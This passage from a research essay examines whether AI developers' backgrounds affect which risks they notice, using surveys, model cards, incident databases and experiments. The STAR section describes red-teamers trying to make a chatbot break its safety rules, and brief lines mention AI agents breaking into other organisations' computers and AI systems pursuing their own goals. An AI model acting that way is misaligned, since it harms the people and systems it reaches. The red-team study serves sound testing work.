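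A similar difference appears when researchers name their concerns unprompted. In O'Donovan's survey, 8% of women and 4% of men named bias as their greatest concern. This is some of the better evidence that the makeup of the field affects which risks come to mind. Still, having more women in the sample would have changed the overall result only slightly. Women made up 18% of the sample, and if they had made up half and answered the same way, the share of researchers naming bias would have risen from a little under 5% to about 6%.

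Many experts agree with the critics that the field pays more attention to some people than to others. Pew Research Center asked how well the people who design AI take different groups' experiences and views into account.

| Group | Experts who said "very" or "somewhat" well |
|---|---|
| Men | 75% |
| White adults | 73% |
| Asian adults | 50% |
| Women | 44% |
| Black adults | 27% |
| Hispanic adults | 25% |

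Half of the male experts thought designers took women's views into account at least somewhat well, but only 27% of the female experts did. The experts were judging other people's attention, so their answers don't establish what designers notice. One expert described something close to a blind spot, telling Pew that biased models come from "ignorance of the data sources" and not from malicious programmers.

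### Practitioners, politics and experience of discrimination

In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) compared 175 people whose work involved AI with a representative sample of 743 Americans. After removing people who failed attention checks, they analysed answers from 140 practitioners and 516 members of the public.

Respondents each chose the five values they considered most important for AI systems from a list of 12. The public chose safety most often (76%), followed by performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners chose safety and performance less often than the public did, and fairness, inclusiveness and dignity more often. These answers don't fit the popular picture of engineers who care about performance and forget about fairness. When the researchers described a conflict between performance and fairness,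 practitioners were more likely than the public to favour fairness.

The practitioners rated most of the values as less important than the public did. In a regression that controlled for gender, race, politics and education, their ratings of privacy and accountability were roughly a tenth lower than the public's. The shortage of women and Black people among the practitioners explained only about 15% of their lower ratings. Familiarity with machine learning made no clear difference, which weakens the theory that technical training causes the gap. People familiar with user research rated most of the values higher.

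Jakesch and colleagues found a weaker link between experiencing discrimination and caring about fairness than they had expected. Respondents who had experienced discrimination tended to put fairness ahead of privacy, but they didn't rate fairness as more important than other respondents did, or favour it more over performance. Political leaning was a better predictor. Liberals were 15.5% more likely than conservatives to put fairness ahead of performance. Among the AI practitioners, 52% leaned liberal, compared with 26% of the public, and this gap explained about 27% of the difference in how the two groups viewed fairness.

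A company that recruits people who have faced discrimination, hoping that they will value fairness more, might therefore be disappointed, but it could still gain useful knowledge. A man whom a face scanner has repeatedly failed to recognise may rate fairness no higher than his colleagues do and yet be the only one who thinks of testing the scanner on faces like his. Harding's standpoint theory is more about this kind of knowledge, which the questionnaire didn't measure, than about values. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026), a study of how people who build AI agents reason, adds that the questionnaire format couldn't show why anyone preferred one value to another.

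### Employers, and the people missing from the samples

Researchers in industry and at universities gave similar answers to some questions in O'Donovan's survey. 43% of those in industry and 47% of those at universities wanted AI companies to train models only on work whose creators had given explicit permission, and the two groups also answered similarly about considering AI's impact on different parts of society. But industry researchers were more likely to think the public worries too much. Pew likewise found that experts who worked at companies had more confidence in companies.

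Environmental harm is the most suggestive exception. About 2% of university researchers named it as their greatest worry, compared with 0% of those in firms. People in companies may think of it less often, or they may think of it but rank it lower because their employers depend on large data centres. People who care a great deal about energy use may also avoid those employers. Because each person gave only one answer, the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

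Specialists in AI risk take environmental harm more seriously. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The study asked 272 experts about 24 risks in late 2025. The panel gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, if nobody took extra precautions. Even with cost-effective precautions, the panel put the chance of catastrophic environmental harm by 2030 at 12%.

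Experts rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about, and just 34 said they knew about environmental harm. Limiting the raters in this way can change the order of risks a good deal. Overreliance on AI came eighth when the whole panel chose their top three concerns, but twentieth when specialists in it rated its severity, so the specialists seem to have been less worried about it than their colleagues.

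The panel in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* included risk managers at financial companies, government policymakers and staff of national AI safety institutes. Nearly everyone on it had worked on AI risk for at least two years. Most would count as Protectors in Sjöberg's scheme, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually concerned. The panel's high estimates are therefore a poor guide to what developers think.

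Of the 227 panellists who gave their type of employer, nine worked at frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models. With nine people, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 33 percentage points, so a comparison with the 102 university staff could detect only a very large difference. Comparing the panel's 184 men and 71 women would be more precise, but the paper reports answers only for the panel as a whole.

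| Source | People analysed | Who they were | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 | Authors of AI papers, 77% at universities or research organisations | About 4% of those invited |
| AI Impacts | 2,778 | Authors at six leading AI conferences and journals | 15% replied, and women replied less often |
| Pew Research Center | 1,013 | AI experts | Too few Black or Hispanic experts to report separately |
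| Saeri and colleagues | 272 | Specialists in AI risk | Volunteers who may be unusually concerned |
| Jakesch and colleagues | 140 | People working with AI, most of them recruited on Twitter | Volunteers who described their own expertise |
| Field | 111 | Mostly academic researchers | About 10% replied |
| Klymenko and colleagues | 25 | AI developers in Europe | Saw the questions beforehand |

The large surveys mostly reached people who publish, and the two that focused on practitioners were small. O'Donovan and colleagues expect researchers' views to become harder to collect as more AI research moves into companies, which have reasons to keep their staff quiet.

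## Risks developers write down compared with harms that happened

Besides answering surveys, developers write about risk as part of their work, usually in a model card, a document published with an AI model that describes its uses, limits and risks. Researchers can compare the risks developers wrote down with harms that happened.

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, collected 461,181 model cards in July 2024 from Hugging Face, a website where companies and individuals share AI models. Only 64,116 of the cards (14%) had a section on risks, limitations, bias or something similar, and in 52,983 of those sections the developer had left the template's request for details unanswered. Only 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, listed any risks.

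GPT-4o, a language model, extracted 37,401 mentions of risk from these cards and sorted them into seven categories. On samples of 50, its results matched human checks 90% of the time for extraction and 84% for sorting. Rao and colleagues merged the repeats into 2,863 distinct risks, but used all the mentions for the comparison.

Researchers compared the developers' entries with two other collections. The MIT AI Risk Repository held 967 risks, taken from 43 frameworks written by researchers and industry. The AI Incident Database held 869 incidents in January 2025. It is a public collection of cases, drawn mostly from news reports, in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did.

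| Category | Developers' model cards | Researchers' lists | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44.5% | 17.6% | 27.5% |
| System failures and limitations | 37.3% | 23.3% | 23.9% |
| Misinformation | 10.2% | 5.8% | 12.9% |
| Malicious use | 4.0% | 16.6% | 22.4% |
| Privacy and security | 2.9% | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7.0% | 1.5% |
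| Social, economic and environmental harm | 0.5% | 18.1% | 3.6% |

Developers wrote about bias more than any other risk, although critics expect it to be their weakest area. The category includes systems that work worse for some groups, such as a vision system that fails on dark skin. Unequal performance of this kind made up 8.2% of developers' entries and 5.9% of incidents, but only 1.6% of the researchers' lists.

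Researchers' lists also had gaps. Misinformation's share of their lists was less than half its share of incidents. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 14.7% of incidents, compared with 4.6% of researchers' entries and 2.4% of developers'. Researchers wrote more about harms that build up slowly or have rarely happened. For example, AI systems pursuing their own goals made up 7.5% of researchers' entries and 0.3% of incidents.

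Rao and colleagues call developers' neglect of malicious use "a clear blind spot". If they are right, the neglect supports the strong form of the claim about developers. But the gap is smaller than the table suggests, and it could have several explanations other than developers failing to notice the risk.

### What a model card leaves out

The shares in each column add up to 100%, so the more developers write about bias, the smaller the share for malicious use. Leaving the two largest categories out of all three columns corrects for this. Malicious use then makes up 22% of the remaining entries for developers, 28% for researchers and 46% for incidents. The developers' share is still well below the share for incidents, but it is now fairly close to the researchers' share.

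Developers may have written most about bias because the headings in model cards named it. Rao and colleagues took their data from sections with headings such as "Risks, Bias and Limitations", and the two largest categories in what developers wrote were bias and the system's limitations. Developers might have written more about fraud if a heading had mentioned criminal use.

Copying distorts the shares further. Of the 64,116 risk sections, 96% were exact duplicates, including the unanswered templates. People who adapt a popular model often reuse its card too, so one developer's worry about bias can be counted hundreds of times. The figures so partly reflect which models were popular, and a copied section is very little evidence of what the person who copied it had noticed.

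The cards and the incidents also concern different kinds of system. Language models make up 62% of the models on Hugging Face, whereas many recorded harms involve single-purpose systems, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The developer of a translation model has little reason to warn about fake videos. One developer of a text-to-video model wrote that it "outputs realistic faces" but didn't mention scams, so it is unclear whether the developer had fraud in mind or was only describing picture quality.

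Even a carefully written card can leave out risks that its author noticed. Developers write cards for users, and may omit a danger that seems obvious or that they consider somebody else's responsibility, as the engineering student did with misuse. The cards contain 912 mentions of fraud and manipulation, so some developers had certainly thought of these risks. The rest may have overlooked them or chosen not to write them down.

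### Incident databases as a yardstick

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists six steps that must happen before a harm appears in an incident database: someone detects the harm, recognises AI as the cause, records it and reports it, and then the database's maintainers pick up the report and judge it to be within scope. Suppose that each step lets through 80% of fraud cases but only 50% of cases in which a chatbot slowly makes someone dependent on it. About 26% of the fraud cases would reach the database (0.8⁶), compared with 1.6% of the dependence cases (0.5⁶). If the two harms were equally common, fraud would appear in the database about 17 times as often.

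The percentages are invented, but researchers who use these databases describe a bias in the same direction. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) explains that the databases it used define an incident as a single event, so harms that accumulate over months or years seldom appear. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, gives subtle persuasion and growing dependence as examples of such harms. It also notes that the records contain no accounts from the children themselves.

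The AI Incident Database relies on media reports, almost all in English. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) adds that a single enthusiastic volunteer often submits many of the reports about an incident, so the number of reports is a poor measure of public interest. According to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), the people who submit and review cases may also have biases related to politics, gender and nationality. The database could therefore miss some harms when it is used to check which risks developers overlook.

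A different collection of incidents can produce a different ranking. *RealHarm*, from the testing company Giskard, reviewed publicly reported failures of language-model applications and found that misinformation was the most common hazard. Compared with that collection, fraud would no longer be the obvious omission from developers' cards.

Researchers' lists are even harder to compare with incidents. A framework is meant to cover every kind of risk, so its author may list fraud and environmental harm once each, even if fraud is far more common. Fraud's 4.6% share of the lists is therefore weak evidence that researchers overlook it. A low share of incidents also doesn't show that researchers worry too much about a risk. The incident data end in January 2025, before the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. Those incidents make the 7.5% share of entries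 about AI systems pursuing their own goals look less excessive than it did in January 2025.

### What companies tell their investors

Incentives could produce some of the same gaps. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared AI incidents with the risks that companies report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They collected 9,001 incidents up to September 2026. Of these, 1,901 involved a company with suitable filings from both before and after the incident. For each incident, they checked whether the company had ever told investors about that type of risk.

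Companies had disclosed the type of risk in advance for 67% of system failures, such as crashes and security holes, but for only 2% of harms to society as a whole, such as disinformation and concentration of power. The difference also appeared within single companies such as Alphabet, Google's parent, which had disclosed the risk for 66% of its system failures and none of its harms to society.

These filings are a poor record of what engineers noticed, because companies write them for investors and the law requires only risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues argue that a risk enters the filings when it could cost the company money. Fraud fits this explanation fairly well. Companies never disclosed the type of risk for 42% of fraud incidents, most of which involved an outsider or a user misusing the system. The victims bore most of the harm,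 and the law largely shields platforms from liability for what third parties post. Developers might leave fraud out of a model card for similar reasons.

Before 2024, companies failed to disclose the risk type in their filings for 85% of incidents in which AI demeaned or misrepresented a social group, compared with 3% from 2024 on. The makeup of technical staff can't have changed nearly that much, since women's share of AI authors and inventors has barely moved in most countries since 2010. ChatGPT's release and new regulation are more likely causes, though Allmendinger and colleagues could not separate their effects. Their sample also leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

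### When a conference asked about harm

In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required every paper to include a statement of its possible effects on society, good and bad. The conference gave little guidance, so authors mostly had to think of the effects themselves. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected all 1,898 statements in *AI Ethics Statements* (2021). About 90% of the papers made some attempt, and the other 10% effectively opted out, some by writing only "Not applicable".

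For *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos read 300 of the statements and sorted them by theme. Bias was again the most common harm, appearing in 24%, followed by unreliable systems (21%) and privacy (19%). The environment appeared in 10% and effects on jobs in 6%.

A statement may omit a harm only because its author was in a hurry. The average statement was about seven sentences long, and Ashurst and colleagues cite a small survey in which just under half of the authors had spent less than an hour on theirs. *That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 20 computer science researchers. They generally thought it important to consider unintended consequences but rarely did so, because they had no set process for it and academic life rewards fast publication. Incentives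 therefore affect what researchers notice as well as what they write down, since people who never set aside time to look for harms will miss some they could have found.

NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist in 2021, which makes later papers less useful as evidence of which risks developers noticed. The version in *Mechanism-Aware Ensemble Conditioning for Data-Limited Emulation of Extreme Events* (2026) lists examples of harm, including disinformation, surveillance and unfair decisions, and allows "N/A" as an answer if a reason is given. The paper answers "N/A" and gives the reason that the work has no societal impact.

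Karamolegkou, Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP*, added the comparison group that the NeurIPS studies lack. They collected 1,580 ethics statements from 2022 and 2023 papers on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with language. Over a third named no ethical concern. The rest most often named bias, misuse and privacy. The researchers then asked 200 people, some NLP professionals or advanced users and the others regular users, to write down any concerns about the technology before showing them a list.

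The professionals mostly repeated concerns that were already in the papers, while the regular users added many that were not, including isolation, overdependence, the devaluation of qualifications and loss of control over AI. Both groups answered the same open question, which makes this some of the better evidence for the strong form of the claim. But professionals also wrote the papers, so it is unsurprising that other professionals gave similar answers. The participants were volunteers who found the survey online, and nobody checked which of their concerns were realistic. Professionals rated environmental harm as more worrying than regular users did.

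### What researchers choose to study

Older research looks at what papers are about. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, Abeba Birhane and colleagues analysed 100 of the most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, another machine-learning conference. They found that 87% of the papers presented performance as a value, as *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) reports, and that only a small fraction dealt with social needs or possible harms. In *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), Birhane argues that even technical values such as accuracy are not politically neutral. That fits Longino's view that people rarely notice an assumption their whole field shares.

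The study is now mainly of historical interest because the papers it examined appeared before ChatGPT. It also shows less than critics sometimes suggest about whether researchers notice harms. Researchers who leave harms out of a paper when nobody has asked about them may still be able to name some easily. When NeurIPS did ask, nine in ten papers included an answer.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, selected from 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. They compared research from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with research from six American universities. Company research concentrated on training models to behave as intended and testing them before release, while university researchers did most of the influential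 work on ethics and bias.

Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers for topics they considered high-risk once a system is in use, such as medicine, finance and persuasion. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers covered any of them. The difference is small and varies by topic.

| Topic | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 0.5% | 1.5% |
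| Medicine | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| False statements and coding errors | 1.6% | 0.8% |

Companies published proportionally less than universities on misinformation and medicine, about the same on persuasion, and twice as much on errors. From MacKenzie's account, we would expect makers to notice faults of this last kind. But the counts are small, with only six company papers on persuasion and similar behaviour, and a keyword search of titles and abstracts can miss relevant work.

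The study also excluded system cards, the documents in which companies describe the risks of their own models. Strauss and colleagues note that these cards acknowledge the risk of persuasion, so the companies had noticed it even though they published little research on it. They blame the lack of research on commercial incentives and a philosophy that stresses catastrophic risks. They also note that researchers constantly move between universities and company laboratories. That makes differences in training a less likely explanation, though researchers who want to study bias may prefer to stay at a university.

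### Who wrote the documents

Nearly all of these studies lack the information needed to link a gap to the writer's background.

| Study | What the researchers recorded about the writers |
|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | Nothing, only the model each card described |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | Company |
| Nanayakkara and colleagues | Name |
| Ashurst and colleagues | Name, type of employer, country and the paper's subject |
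| Karamolegkou and colleagues | Nothing for the papers; basic demographics and familiarity with NLP for the survey |
| Strauss and colleagues | Institution |

Related studies also record little about who wrote the papers they examine. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) found that 41 of 80 papers on the security of language systems did not discuss ethics. The only author details it recorded were institution and country. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) left even authors' seniority for later research.

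The closest proxy for researchers' training is the subject of their NeurIPS papers. Researchers opted out of the impact statement in a quarter of theory papers, compared with 1% of papers on the social aspects of machine learning. Opt-out rates varied much less by employer and region, from 7% to 11% across types of employer and from 9% to 12% across North America, Europe and Asia. However, NeurIPS had told researchers they could opt out if their work was very theoretical, so the difference between subjects may reflect the papers more than the people who wrote them.

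The dataset that Ashurst and colleagues released names each paper's authors. Another researcher could look up what these authors studied and compare which harms people with different degrees named in papers on the same subject.

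## Experiments on who finds which failures

Unlike model cards and impact statements, experiments can show whether different people notice different problems, because a researcher can give everyone the same material and record who they are and what each person finds. The best-known test of this kind, by DeWitt Dearborn and Herbert Simon in 1958, examined whether managers from different departments see different problems in the same company.

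### Twenty-three managers and a steel company

O'Reilly's *I'll See It When I Believe It* describes a study in which 23 middle managers read a detailed case about a steel company and said which problem its new president should deal with first. Six worked in sales, five in production, four in accounting and eight in other jobs. Of the sales executives, 83% put sales first, compared with 29% of everyone else.

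That is five of the six sales executives, compared with five of the 17 others. If department made no difference, a result at least this lopsided would occur about 3% of the time. If one of those five sales executives had answered differently, the figure would have been 13%.

Each manager also gave only one answer, as the AI researchers did when O'Donovan and colleagues asked them for their greatest worry. A sales executive who put sales first may have also seen the problems in production but ranked them second.

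The managers still worked in those departments, so their current roles could explain the result. James Walsh's *Selectivity and selective perception* (1988) instead measured managers' entire work histories, as well as their beliefs and how they handled information in a loosely defined business problem. It found that, contrary to the prevailing view, these managers were not "simple-minded information processors".

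Beyer, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (1997) replicated both studies in *The selective perception of managers revisited* and concluded that their results had differed because they used different procedures. Managers noticed a wider range of problems when the experimenters encouraged them to identify more. If the same is true of developers, asking them for a second and third answer would shrink some of their apparent blind spots.

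But the replication also found that most of the links between managers' experience in an area and what they perceived were negative. Experience seemed to narrow their view more often than it sharpened it, which is closer to a real blind spot. Beyer and colleagues call this "selective imperception", and it resembles Veblen's trained incapacity. Under Walsh's theory, the managers' beliefs should have explained the link between experience and perception, but they did not.

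These managers were all reading about someone else's company, but Waller, Huber and Glick (1995), in *Functional Background as A Determinant of Executives' Selective Perception*, studied how top executives perceived their own. The executives' backgrounds affected which changes they perceived in the company's effectiveness, but not which changes they perceived outside the company. This may be because outside news reaches every executive, whereas executives have to choose what to look at when judging how well a company is doing. Similarly, AI developers with different backgrounds may be equally aware of a widely reported hazard, such as bias, but check different things before deciding that a system works.

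Later research on executives is no more consistent. Stimpert and Duhaime (2008), in *How Influential is Experience?*, found no association between executives' careers and their beliefs about how to run a company with many different businesses. They also describe two earlier studies of comparable samples of large companies, only one of which found that a chief executive's background predicted whether the company would expand by buying other firms. Researchers who study how managers think would expect such conflicts, since two people with the same career can draw different lessons from it.

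### The same assignment for 400 engineers

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) reports the closest equivalent experiment with AI developers. About 400 machine-learning engineers each wrote a program to predict people's mathematics scores from details on a job application, and applied it to 20,000 people. Because the researchers knew these people's real scores, they could check independently which predictions were wrong. The surveys of risk perception lack such a check. The researchers also tested the programs on pairs of applicants identical except for gender, to see whether the predicted score changed.

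About four-fifths of the engineers were taking a machine-learning course at a large university, where the task was graded homework. The rest were freelancers with nearly four years' experience on average. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of four groups. Three groups received data with a realistic sampling flaw, like company data that covers only the people the company hired.

| Data | Help | Result |
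|---|---|---|
| Flawed sample | None | Comparison group |
| Sound sample | None | Less bias |
| Flawed sample | A reminder that algorithms can be biased | More accurate, mainly because errors varied less |
| Flawed sample | The reminder and a plain-language paper on correcting such samples | Less bias among engineers who understood the advice, but most didn't follow it, and the programs were worse than with the reminder alone |

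Flawed data caused most of the bias. About a third of the benefit of sound data came from extra effort. Engineers who received sound data worked longer and responded more to incentives. An hour of work improves the result more when the data is good, so these engineers had more reason to work longer.

Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that engineers wrote less biased programs if they were women, belonged to a minority, or scored low on a test of implicit bias about gender and careers. This counts against the idea that a woman will write fairer code than a man with the same training. It is weaker evidence about Black and Latino engineers, who made up only about 5% of the participants, or roughly 20 people.

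Women's errors were no smaller than men's, but they were different. Two men were more likely to make similar errors than a man and a woman were, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's cancelled more of the errors than averaging two men's.

Averaging two programs' predictions reduces error more when their errors are less correlated. Suppose each program has an average squared error of 100 points and neither consistently guesses too high or too low. If *r* is the correlation between their errors, the average of their predictions has an average squared error of 50 × (1 + *r*). That is 50 when the errors are uncorrelated (*r* = 0) and 80 when *r* = 0.6. A woman who joins a team of men can therefore improve its predictions without being more accurate than they are, if her errors are less correlated with theirs.

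Averaging can't remove an error that everyone makes. If flawed data lead every program to underrate women by ten points, the average will underrate them by ten points too. A mixed team's predictions would be more accurate overall but could still have all the bias that came with the data.

The reminder helps separate failing to notice bias from failing to fix it. If the engineers wrote biased programs because bias had never occurred to them, telling them about it should have reduced the bias. Instead, it mainly made their errors less scattered. The engineers who understood the technical paper did reduce bias, which suggests that many of the others lacked a method more than awareness. But the reminder was general, and a colleague who said exactly who was missing from the data might have achieved more.

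The main limit of the experiment is that the researchers chose the data. At a company, developers help decide whose records, voices or faces to collect, and a blind spot could do the most damage at that stage. The lab in Cech's story about facial recognition may have had excellent programmers, but they tried the software only on faces like their own. The experiment shows that flawed data matter more than the programmer, but not who would have noticed the flaw in time to collect better data. Cowgill and colleagues also warn that many of their results may be specific to this setting.

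### Who attacks a chatbot and who judges its answers

Red teams offer a more direct test, since their job is to find failures. In *STAR*, Google researchers Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) note that earlier red teams were mostly white, heterosexual and without disabilities, and often had more men than women. They recruited a more varied group of 313 people. In January 2024, 225 of them held 8,360 conversations in which they tried to make a chatbot break its safety rules, and 286 judged whether it had. Many people did both, but nobody judged a conversation they had already seen.

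Each attacker received computer-generated instructions that named a rule to break. For hate speech and discriminatory stereotypes, the instructions also named a group to target by race, gender or both. Members of the targeted group made half of these attacks, and other people made the rest. Weidinger and colleagues thought members might attack more realistically, because people tend to know the insults and stereotypes aimed at them.

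Members of the targeted group were not significantly better at provoking a failure. But the instructions told every attacker whom to target, so the experiment didn't test whether attackers would have thought of that group themselves. To study the kind of failure in Cech's story, researchers would have to let attackers choose their own targets and then compare the choices.

Group membership made more difference to the judging. For hate speech, members of the targeted group said the chatbot had broken the rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for other people. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. With the two rules combined, the figure for members was 45%. The paper gives the combined figure for other people as 30% in one place and 39% in another, but only 39% is close to the figures for the separate rules.

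On hate speech, matching judges to the targeted group added about nine reports per hundred conversations. But only 17% of the conversations went to both sets of judges, so differences between the conversations could explain some of the gap.

The judges' written reasons suggest that the two groups also objected to different things. Members of the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes, such as the idea that a group is naturally good at mathematics. Other judges more often objected when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's offensive remark. Replacing one group with the other would therefore add some objections and lose others, so a company would probably do better to use both.

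It is harder to say whether the extra reports identified extra failures. A judge may report more because she recognises an insult that others miss, or because she takes the same insult more seriously. No independent record could settle which conversations broke the rule. Weidinger and colleagues argue that the people a remark targets have the best claim to say whether it is hateful. On that view, matched judges found more failures, but someone who rejects it could conclude only that they reported more.

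Even matched judges often disagreed. Weidinger and colleagues found a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50 across all the rules, on a scale where 0 means people agree no more than by chance and 1 means they always agree. When two judges' ratings were far apart, a third judge read their reasons and gave another rating. Some of the disagreement was about what the instructions meant, such as whether a hateful character in a story counts as promoting hate. One person's judgment of a conversation is thus an unreliable guide to how the rest of their group would judge it.

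Race, gender and region also appear to influence what people find objectionable when they label online content. Weidinger and colleagues cite several studies as evidence, including *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) by Goyal and colleagues and the DICES dataset (2023) of safety ratings for chatbot conversations. A majority vote among raters can hide this effect. If two of ten raters belong to the insulted group and only those two see the insult, the majority label will be "not insulting".

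### What red teams look for and what users report

Instructions may affect what a red team finds more than its makeup does. Weidinger and colleagues used software to sort four sets of conversations into 20 topics. One set was their own. Two came from earlier red teams with more open-ended instructions, one run by the AI company Anthropic and the other at DEF CON, a hacker conference. The last contained real conversations in which users had flagged something undesirable in a chatbot's behaviour. Their counts for five of the topics give these shares:

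| Topic | Anthropic red team | DEF CON red team | STAR red team | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with malicious acts | 21% | 1% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Passwords and account security | 0.2% | 12% | 0.3% | 3% |
| Gender and race bias, mostly about women | 4% | 1% | 25% | 2% |
| Advice and recommendations | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1% | 30% |
| Images and software | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0% | 13% |

Even when free to choose their attacks, the Anthropic and DEF CON teams each concentrated on a few kinds that their instructions hadn't singled out, and the two teams chose different ones. Weidinger and colleagues think red teamers tend towards familiar or easy weaknesses, especially when they are rewarded for finding harms that are easy to identify. The teams differed in both their members and their instructions, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed to the difference in their choices.

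The users' complaints had little in common with any red team's work. Advice and recommendations made up 30% of the conversations users flagged, but under 1% of the three red teams' 11,626 conversations. This gap doesn't show that the red teams couldn't recognize bad advice, because they were looking for abuse and broken safety rules, not problems like a poor restaurant recommendation. People also often ask chatbots for advice, so they have more occasions to complain about it. And the sorting software may have grouped conversations by writing style as well as by subject.

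Still, this is a useful measure of how a laboratory exercise differs from a product in use. A red team could double in size without finding much of what annoyed these users, because the users found different failures from those a red team finds. User-led audits try to draw on what users know. For example, DeVos and colleagues (2022) studied how ordinary users uncover harmful behaviour in algorithms. Users seem best placed to find faults that appear in everyday tasks, but they are less able to find faults that can't be seen from a single account, such as a slightly higher rejection rate for one group of applicants.

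### Instructions, lists and tools

The instructions in *STAR* worked as a kind of checklist, and they exposed a failure that testing for race and gender separately could have missed. Neither race nor gender alone made a significant difference to how readily the chatbot produced hate or stereotypes, but combinations of the two did. The chatbot was more likely to produce such output about some groups of non-white women.

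Weidinger and colleagues did not have a second team attack the same chatbot without instructions, so they can't say how many more failures testers found because of the instructions. They also limited the instructions to five elements, because people can keep only so much in mind. As a result, no tester was assigned religion, age or disability as a target, and Karin's users who stammer would also have gone untested. Such instructions may also hinder specialists who want to follow a hunch.

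Another approach is to give people a list of harms and ask which might occur. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, did this with 251 students at two European universities, most of them in science and engineering. The students read short scenarios about flawed AI systems for diagnosing disease or hiring staff. Each scenario named someone who might be affected, such as a patient, a job applicant or the system's developer, and students chose up to two harms that person might suffer.

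Students most often chose worse health as the harm to patients, and this reached 80% for one type of flaw. For job applicants, the most common choice was usually a lost opportunity, which reached 72%. The students were imagining other people's interests, however, so the results don't show what patients or developers would have named themselves. Each scenario drew only about 16 answers. The harms students chose varied significantly with the type of flaw, at the usual 5% level, in only one of eight tests.

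The list also produced false alarms. Some students chose technology-facilitated violence for scenarios that contained no violence, even though all of them had attended a one-hour lecture on AI bias and harm. A developer with a similar list might consider harms she would otherwise have forgotten, but might also spend time on harms her system can't cause. If her colleagues come to expect this, they may stop taking the list seriously.

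Language models can now write such lists. For *ECHO*, Tantalaki and colleagues used GPT-4 to suggest who might be affected and to draft the scenarios. A related tool, *AHA!* by Buçinca and colleagues (2023), generates examples of harm for people assessing an AI system. Tantalaki and colleagues say such work can reveal harms that even experienced developers might overlook. *ECHO* can't show how large this gain is, because it pooled GPT-4's answers with the students' and had no comparison group working without a list.

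The people who write a list of harms also decide which harms others can find with it. The taxonomy behind *ECHO* includes harms to society as a whole, such as environmental damage and deeper institutional inequality. Tantalaki and colleagues left this category off the students' list because such harms are hard to trace to a particular design decision. Developers using the students' list would get no help finding these harms, which developers already mention least in their model cards.

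## Backgrounds of the AI safety and AI ethics communities

The AI safety research community is concerned chiefly with severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI, and the AI ethics research community with discrimination, lack of accountability and other social harms of AI in use. Technical training does not seem to determine which of these risks people notice, since many people in both communities trained as computer scientists, yet the two have spent years arguing about whose concerns matter more.

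### Who works on AI safety

Direct data on the backgrounds of AI safety researchers are scarce. The usual substitute is a survey of effective altruism, a movement that seeks the ways of helping others that do the most good, because many of AI safety's early members and funders came from it. Of the 2,078 respondents to the 2024 survey, 69% were men and 75% were white. 70% leaned left, 4.5% leaned right and 7% were libertarians. Their average age was 32, and almost 30% of those who named a university had attended one in the world's top 25.

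The survey's respondents volunteered, and its organisers suspect that less committed members are less likely to take part. Many respondents also have nothing to do with AI. A rough count in 2025 put the AI safety field at about 1,100 full-time workers, up from 400 in 2022, with 600 of the 1,100 in technical research. Even if all 1,100 had answered the survey, they would have been only about half of the respondents.

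The field may also be changing faster than the surveys can show. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS, a mentorship programme for new researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years.

### Who studies AI ethics

Two conferences, FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society), publish much of the work in AI ethics. In *Are AI Ethics Conferences Different and More Diverse*, Acuna and Liang compared the people who wrote 381 papers at these conferences with those who wrote 14,179 papers at ten leading computer science conferences. The papers date from 2018 to 2020, so the figures are old. The table compares these figures with those from the survey of effective altruists.

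| | Effective altruists, 2024 | AI ethics authors, 2018–2020 | Computer science authors, 2018–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 69% | 68% | 79% |
| White | 75% | 52% | 37% |
| Based in the United States | | 74% | 42% |
| Usually publish in computer science or AI | | 70% | 88% |

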